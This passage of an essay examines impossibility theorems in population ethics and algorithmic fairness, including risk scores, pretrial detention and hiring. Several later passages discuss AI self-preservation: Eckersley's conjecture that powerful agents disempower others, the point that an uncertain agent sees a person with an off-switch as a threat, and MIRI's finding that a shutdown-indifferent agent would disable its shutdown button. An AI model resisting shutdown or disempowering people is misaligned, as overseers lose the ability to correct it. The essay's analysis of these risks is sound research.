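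Arrhenius, in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, doubts that the values really conflict at these steps. When everybody moves to 99, the best-off lose two points and the others gain four, so the best things in life may improve overall. He also describes lives that are splendid for sixty years and end with twenty years of horrible suffering. These lives could be barely worth living and still contain all the best things in life, so there would be no loss of quality to weigh against the larger number of people.

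His other objection is that the imprecision has to spread too far. Suppose one very well-off person loses slightly, and some badly off people each gain at least as much. Even if the change is hard to judge when only one person gains, it should become a clear improvement if enough people do. Parfit's solution requires the two populations to stay unranked however many people gain, which seems hard to believe.

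### If one principle is false

Leaving pairs unranked makes less sense if one of the principles is mistaken. Huemer thinks Quality is mistaken and defends the Repugnant Conclusion. The argument for preferring B to A is that everyone who would exist in either population has a selfish reason to prefer B. The original million gain a point, and the others would rather have a life at level 1 than no life. Preferring D to B requires only that equality isn't bad in itself.

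Most people's only objection to these premises is their intuition that A is better than D. Huemer gives several reasons not to trust it. We may be imagining which population we would rather live in, which ignores its size. We are also bad at adding up small amounts. If you folded a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick in half fifty times, it would be about 18 million miles thick, but most people guess less than a hundred feet. And it is hard to tell from a description whether a dull life is slightly good or slightly bad.

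Theories that avoid the Repugnant Conclusion also have strange implications. On one such theory, the best population is the one with the highest average welfare. Suppose a hundred people are at welfare level 100. Adding one person in agony at −100 lowers the average to about 98, while adding a hundred people with good lives at 50 lowers it to 75. On this theory, it is therefore better to add the person in agony.

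These are good reasons to be less confident in Quality, but giving it up doesn't solve the problem. Huemer's argument suggests that the population with the greatest total welfare is always better. If so, D would still be better than A even if D contained another million people at −100, since its total would be 500 million. Thomas shows that other plausible principles lead to the same kind of result. For people who accept the Repugnant Conclusion, *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics* (Arrhenius 2011) offers a theorem that replaces Quality with a weaker condition. Thomas found a mistake in its proof but proved a slightly weaker version.

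Some would accept one unwelcome principle, but Eckersley replies that it would be irresponsible to build that principle into a system while people disagree so much. This argument is about what to build, so it could be right even if Huemer is right about populations. However, it assumes that a system that leaves options unranked avoids taking sides.

### Acting without a ranking

An agent that leaves some options unranked still needs a way to decide what to do. Eckersley lists several possibilities, including doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random, looking for a clearly better option, and treating the unranked options as equally good. He concedes that none is ideal.

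Treating unranked options as equal brings the contradiction back. If A is unranked against both B and D, and the agent counts it as equal to each, then it must also count B and D as equal, although D is better than B. Doing nothing usually leads to one of the outcomes anyway. Asking a person may be sensible, but Eckersley notes that the same tensions appear when human supervisors choose between pairs of options.

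The most natural rule, which allows any option unless a better one is available, also favors some of the conflicting principles over others. Suppose that Egalitarian Dominance is secure and that every settled comparison is a strict preference.

| Principles left unsettled | Options the agent may choose | Odd result |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance Addition and Quality | A or D | B is ruled out but A is not |
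| Inequality Aversion and Quality | B or D | C is ruled out but B is not |
| Dominance Addition and Inequality Aversion | A or B | C is ruled out but B is not |

In the first row, the agent may choose A but not B, even though everyone in A is better off in B and the extra people in B have lives worth living. Dominance Addition was meant to rule this out. In the other two rows, the agent may keep the unequal population B but may not choose C, which Inequality Aversion was meant to rule out.

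A series of swaps can also leave the agent worse off, as with preferential gaps in general. In the first row, the agent may swap D for A and then A for C, where everybody is worse off than in D.

Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, restates the principles in terms of choices and shows that a similar conflict arises without any ranking. If D is available, it is wrong to choose C, because everybody would be worse off. If it is wrong to choose C, it is also wrong to choose B, which has less equality and a lower average. If B is wrong, so is A, and if A is wrong, so is D. Every option is then wrong, which Arrhenius finds implausible because it should always be possible to avoid acting wrongly.

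An agent that follows the rule in the table avoids this result only because it breaks the chain at one point. It still does better than a theory that gives no verdict whenever there is a cycle. Arrhenius points out that such a theory could not even rule out an extra option in which everybody has a terrible life, whereas an agent with a partial order can rank that option below the rest.

### Eckersley's advice and two conjectures

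Eckersley concludes that high-stakes machine learning systems, such as autonomous weapons, risk scores in criminal justice, or software that allocates doctors' time, should not use objective functions that rank every outcome. He thinks using such a function is an ethical "type error", and that these systems should always be uncertain about the best action in some cases. Learning the objective from people would not solve the problem if the result is still a complete ranking, and averaging over several possible rankings would not solve it either if the system then maximizes the average.

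This advice is most convincing for decisions that affect how many people will exist. A hospital dividing a doctor's time among its present patients doesn't face the cycle from A to D. Eckersley expects similar conflicts between almost any competing objectives, and cites the theorems about risk scores from Chouldechova and from Kleinberg and colleagues. Those theorems show that no score has certain properties together, and leaving two scores unranked doesn't produce one that has them all. Because the theorems don't involve a cycle of options, Eckersley's two results don't apply to them.

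He ends with two conjectures, neither of which he proves:

- **Totalitarian convergence.** Powerful agents that are certain of an open-ended objective, and always want more of it, will try to disable or disempower other agents in all or almost all cases.
- **Pluralistic non-convergence.** Powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not try to do so unless the other agents are a probable threat to a wide range of objectives.

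The exception in the second conjecture could cover most of the cases people worry about. An agent that is unsure which of the four rankings is right can usually satisfy any of them better if it keeps running, so a person who can switch it off is a threat whichever ranking is right. Uncertainty would make the agent defer only if that person's decision were informative, as in the off-switch game.

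## What the formal models leave out

Eckersley weakened the ranking but kept the usual method, which is to write moral requirements as mathematical conditions and check whether they can all hold at once. Most replies to the impossibility theorems use the same method. A more radical objection is that such conditions can't capture an idea like fairness, so repairing one premise doesn't fix the main mistake. Critics who make this objection mostly study algorithms in courts, hiring and welfare.

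### The formalism trap

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, describe five traps for people who try to build fair algorithms. One, the formalism trap, is to assume that a mathematical definition can capture the full meaning of fairness. They argue that no such definition can, because fairness is procedural, contextual and contestable.

Discrimination law considers reasons and process as well as results. An employer who fires somebody for their race breaks the law, but may legally fire the same person for a different reason. American regulators also have a rule of thumb that treats a hiring rate for one group below 80% of another's as a sign of possible discrimination. This is only the first step in a legal case. The employer can answer that the hiring test is necessary for the job, and the applicant can reply that an equally good test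 would exclude fewer people. A programmer who turns the 80% rule into a definition of fairness leaves out these later steps.

Fairness is contextual because the same error can be trivial in one setting and serious in another. Software that wrongly lets a weak applicant through to an interview wastes an hour of the employer's time, while software that wrongly labels a defendant high risk may lead a court to jail them. Fairness is also contestable because legislators, judges and campaigners keep changing what counts as discrimination. Developers who write one definition into code take a side in that dispute, often without any public decision.

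These omissions are good reasons not to call a system fair just because it passes a test, but they weaken the theorems less. If fairness requires calibration and equal error rates, adding a requirement about procedure can't make the first two compatible. To defeat the impossibility claim, a critic would have to show that fairness never required one of them. Selbst and colleagues don't try to show this. They accept that definitions of fairness conflict, and conclude that we can't choose between them by mathematics alone.

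Criticizing the formal models doesn't require abandoning mathematics. Different definitions of fairness can address different groups' problems. The danger is that designers will declare the problem solved because their software meets one of them. The people the software scores usually have little say in that decision.

A related mistake is to model the software but not the people who use it. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 30% of the non-reoffenders in each of two groups. If judges detain 90% of these people in one group and 50% in the other, they wrongly detain 27% of the first group's non-reoffenders and 15% of the second's, although the tool's error rates are equal. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2026) cites a study that found a similar effect in Kentucky. Risk scores there helped white defendants more than black defendants, because judges in mostly white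 rural counties relaxed bail more than judges in mixed urban ones. Within a county, the two groups gained about equally.

Narayanan concludes that fairness belongs to the whole system of decisions, so asking whether an algorithm is fair is a category error, and the debate over incompatible criteria only seems profound. This goes too far if a court follows the algorithm's scores closely, since the court's decisions then have the same error rates as the scores. Where judges often overrule the scores, Narayanan is right that a proof about scores has little bearing on how defendants are treated.

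### Keeping the contradictory measures

If no single definition is enough, developers could use several even though they conflict. In the position paper *Embracing Contradiction*, Gordon Dai and Yunze Xiao (2025) argue that inconsistency between measures of fairness, privacy or neutrality need not block responsible AI, and that developers should treat it as useful.

One argument for keeping several measures of fairness is moral. Each measure reflects what some group of people means by fairness, so dropping one silences that group. Another argument is that several partial measures preserve more of a complicated concept, just as separate tests of verbal, social and practical ability reveal more about intelligence than one test does. Political neutrality is a further example. The philosopher John Rawls thought no institution could be neutral in its effects on what people come to believe, but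 neutrality can still be a matter of degree. In a test of nine language models, refusing political questions scored perfectly for safety but poorly for usefulness, while presenting several reasonable views was fair but risked overwhelming the user.

Their practical claim is that training a model on conflicting goals stops it from exploiting the quirks of any one measure, but the evidence for this is weaker. One of their examples is PCGrad, a method that helped a model both label the objects in photographs of rooms and judge their distance. No theorem prevents a model from doing both jobs well. PCGrad also works by removing the part of each goal's adjustment to the model that opposes the other's, so the gain came from reducing the conflict.

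Keeping every measure helps an auditor look for warning signs, but a court still needs one rule for its hearings, and somebody has to decide how much of each violation to accept. Dai and Xiao recommend setting these tolerances openly. People can then see the choice but still have to argue about it, as Selbst and colleagues would expect.

### Isolated decisions

Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, accepts that the fairness theorem is mathematically correct. He writes that it is strictly impossible to satisfy all the definitions of fairness "when making decisions about individuals in an unequal society". In his view, this looks like a limit on justice only to people who treat the decision as the only thing they can change.

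Green's best argument concerns perfect prediction, one of the theorem's exceptions. If a tool made no mistakes, its scores would be calibrated and its error rates would be zero for every group. But if a court detained everyone the tool flagged before trial, and Broward County's recorded reoffending rates were accurate, it would still jail 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants. Green attributes such gaps to past and present discrimination, so he thinks the court would be punishing black communities for conditions that others imposed on them. Meeting both criteria is therefore not enough for justice, though each may still be necessary.

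Green borrows an alternative from legal scholars and philosophers who faced similar dilemmas about equality. In college admissions, for instance, applying one standard to everyone carries forward the effects of unequal schools, while special treatment for some applicants causes bitter disputes. Improving the worse schools would narrow the gap before anyone applies, and creating more routes to a good life without a degree would make rejection matter less. He calls the first kind of reform relational and the second structural.

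For pretrial detention, relational reform means reducing the difference in risk between groups. Green cites research finding that better access to education, welfare and affordable housing reduces crime. He also wants legislatures to repeal laws that criminalised some behaviour in order to subjugate minorities.

Structural reform means making the consequences of a high risk score less severe. Several jurisdictions have stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and have seen no rise in reoffending. Some programmes respond to high risk with practical support. Green cites a study finding that detention prevents some crime in the short term but makes defendants more likely to offend later, with no net effect on crime. Detention also makes conviction more likely and harms job prospects.

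Chouldechova's formula for sentencing disparities shows how much the structural approach can achieve. If a flag added one month to a sentence instead of twelve, the gap in average sentence between non-reoffenders in the invented groups A and B would fall from 3.6 months to about nine days. The error rates would stay just as unequal, but the harm would shrink in proportion to the time a flag adds.

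Narayanan points out that even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, people could still object to jailing somebody for a crime they haven't committed. The legal scholars Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of various crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that detention is justified only for people at extremely high risk of serious crime, and that no existing tool can identify them. If that is right, most detentions are unjustified whichever group the detainees belong to, a problem that the debate about distributing errors between groups overlooks.

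Before applying the usual formal tests, Green would ask whether a gap in the data reflects a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes it worse. If neither is true, he thinks the tests are appropriate. He also sees other uses for algorithms, such as helping states clear old criminal records or directing support to people who need it.

### When decisions change the base rates

Green thinks that modelling his broader idea of equality mathematically would distort it. Other researchers have modelled part of it anyway, by letting decisions change the population they apply to. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) describes a 2018 result by Liu and colleagues, who showed that repeatedly enforcing a rule such as equal selection rates can widen the gap between groups. For example, a bank that has to approve more loans in a poorer group may lend to people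 who then default, which lowers their credit scores for the next round.

In *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024) ask whether a decision-maker could use such effects to equalise base rates. Their main setting is a labour market in which workers decide whether to train after seeing how employers hire.

In an invented example, a job is worth 100 to a worker, and the employer hires everyone who scores above a cutoff on a test. In group A, 80% of skilled applicants pass and 30% of unskilled ones do, so training raises the chance of a job by 50 percentage points and is worth 50. Everyone who can train for less than 50 does so. Training costs more in group D, so fewer people there train.

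| | Group A | Group D, same cutoff | Group D, lower cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled applicants who pass | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Unskilled applicants who pass | 30% | 30% | 35% |
| Value of training | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Applicants who train | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Hired workers who are skilled | 80% | 64% | 80% |

If the employer uses the same cutoff for both groups, the error rates are equal but fewer people in group D become skilled. A lower cutoff for D makes training more rewarding and closes the skill gap, but then the error rates differ. Somerstep and colleagues prove that this conflict holds generally when the employer can change only the cutoff and one group starts with lower skills or higher training costs, because equal error rates then require the same cutoff for both groups.

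The conflict can disappear if the employer weights several skills, only some of which workers can improve. The weights on the improvable skills determine how much workers gain by training. The weights on the others change who gets hired without changing anyone's reason to train, so the employer can use them to adjust the error rates. Somerstep and colleagues show that, with enough skills, many hiring rules make the groups equally productive, with equal error rates and equally reliable hiring decisions. An employer can therefore bring about equal base rates, which people usually treat as a lucky exception to the theorem.

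The result depends on the strong assumption that the employer knows how workers will respond. The proof also covers only one kind of disadvantage at a time, though a simulation with both gave similar results. The hiring rules generally weight the same skill differently depending on the worker's group. Somerstep and colleagues hope their approach will help where the law forbids unequal treatment, but Green notes that openly using a different risk threshold for each race would often break American law. Weighting skills differently by group looks vulnerable to the same legal challenge.

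Their model also describes only where the labour market ends up, not what happens to workers on the way there. Equal outcomes may not last. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) identifies chance and network effects as possible causes of long-run unfairness, even when each decision is fair and rewards merit.

### Whether reforms escape the trade-off

Defenders of the theorem can reply that reformers face the same trade-off for as long as base rates differ. Better schools and housing take years to affect crime, and judges have to decide cases in the meantime. Even a programme that offers support instead of jail has to choose whom to support, and the theorem applies to any score it uses to choose.

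This is correct, but the support programme also shows why Green's argument still matters. The test in the invented example for Chouldechova's formula was unequal on only one measure, the false positive rate, which was higher in group A than in group B. If a flag leads to jail, that difference is a serious injustice. If it leads to an offer of help with housing, a false positive means somebody gets help they could have done without, and the error that matters most is missing a person who needed it. The programme can keep the miss rates equal. The theorem still holds, but few people would insist on equal false positive rates here, at least while there are enough places for everybody.

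Green responds with a political argument that adopting risk scores makes detention look like the proper response to risk and hinders alternatives. Narayanan calls algorithmic fairness "a bandage for a bandage" in cases where the algorithm distracts from a broken institution, but concedes that it is hard to test whether small improvements delay larger reforms. On the evidence so far, the theorem's defenders are right about what a judge can do now, and Green is right that a legislature should not treat the theorem as a limit on what it can do.

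The word "escape" in Green's title is a little misleading, because his relational reform aims at equal base rates, which is the theorem's other exception. Similarly, in the accounting identity, total unfairness depends on how strongly group and outcome are linked as well as on accuracy. The formal work had therefore already identified one thing a reformer would need to change, though not how to change it.

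### Deconfusion

A formal model can therefore be useful to people who think it leaves out most of what matters. A more ambitious version of this defence comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI and did much of the early work on the shutdown problem. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) calls the aim of its research "deconfusion", or making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

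Soares gives the example of infinity. A ten-year-old may wonder how 8 plus infinity can still be infinity, and what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused in much the same way. Modern students aren't confused because later mathematicians worked out clearer concepts that anybody can learn. Similarly, Michael Faraday understood a great deal about electricity and magnetism but could pass it on only through hundreds of pages of notes, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations.

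Soares thinks that ideas like "optimization" and "aiming" an AI system at a goal are still at the earlier stage. Studying them mathematically is meant more to find out what the problem is than to produce a design. This partly answers the worry about formalism, because someone seeking deconfusion looks for where a definition goes wrong, rather than taking it for the whole concept and stopping once software meets it.

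A failed formalization can still teach something. In 2015, Soares and colleagues formalized a sensible-sounding idea, an agent indifferent to being shut down, and found that it would build machines that ignore the shutdown button. Whatever the details of the model, a machine that doesn't care about being stopped has no reason to maintain the means of stopping it.

The defence is weak because people can feel less confused without being less confused. Maxwell could check his equations against Faraday's experiments, but Soares concedes that the case for MIRI's progress rested mostly on abstract arguments, with little to demonstrate. The successes he lists include logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, and early statements of the corrigibility problem. He describes logical induction as a clue to how such reasoning works, not a full explanation.

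The programme has since shrunk considerably. In 2018 Soares announced a new line of research that tested ideas by building software, and said MIRI would keep results private by default. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter*, its top priority is now public communication and policy, because it has become more pessimistic about anybody solving the alignment problem in time. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), the mathematician Abram Demski reported that the change eliminated the Agent Foundations team, which worked on the mathematics of ideal agents. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee said that in their personal opinion the team had been a clear success and many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency.

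The shutdown work partly supports that opinion. Thornley, Holtman and Nayebi all started from the problem that Soares and colleagues stated in 2015, and Holtman and Nayebi still use its five criteria.

### Whether a theorem helped or misled

MIRI's decision to end the team is weak evidence against the team's methods, because sound research can still take too long. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) quotes MIRI's reason for the decision, doubt that such work would produce significant results soon enough.

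Better evidence that a theorem misled people would be that they stopped looking for a solution that existed. The Coleman–Mandula theorem had something like this effect, since the way around it came from physicists working on other problems. The fairness theorems seem to have encouraged the search for solutions. Within a few years, researchers were separating scores from decisions, loosening the criteria and modelling changes in base rates, often in direct response to the proofs.

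A theorem can also draw attention away from a more important question, as in Narayanan's account of hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed audits for bias, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let outsiders check whether its products can predict who will do a job well. When journalists tested one tool that rates applicants by video, it gave the same recording a much higher score after they digitally added glasses or a bookshelf. A tool that rejected people at random would have equal error rates for every group, so it would pass an audit that compared only error rates.

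It is less clear that the theorems are to blame for this. Narayanan argues that the focus on discrimination took hold because it gave computer scientists a tractable problem, lawyers an established body of law and journalists a powerful story. The public reacted to the disparity that ProPublica reported and paid little attention to the proofs. The focus also had some good results. Amazon dropped a tool for screening job applications that was biased against women, and a British police force changed software that flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. But Narayanan finds few such cases after a decade of work.

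A theorem would earn credit if it led people to build something that worked and that they would otherwise have missed. The clearest candidate is the attempt to train agents with preferences only between lives of the same length, which came directly from asking which condition of the shutdown theorems to give up. The relevant test is to compare these agents with ones that developers simply train to obey shutdown requests. If the agents with restricted preferences prove safer when resisting shutdown would benefit them, the theorems will have pointed research in a useful direction. If both kinds do equally well, the theorems will have added an unnecessary complication.

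For the fairness theorems, one could test Green's claim that better scores get in the way of deeper reform by comparing courts that adopted carefully balanced risk scores with similar courts that didn't, and seeing which later detained fewer people. The study would be difficult because places that adopt risk scores may already differ in how much reform they want.
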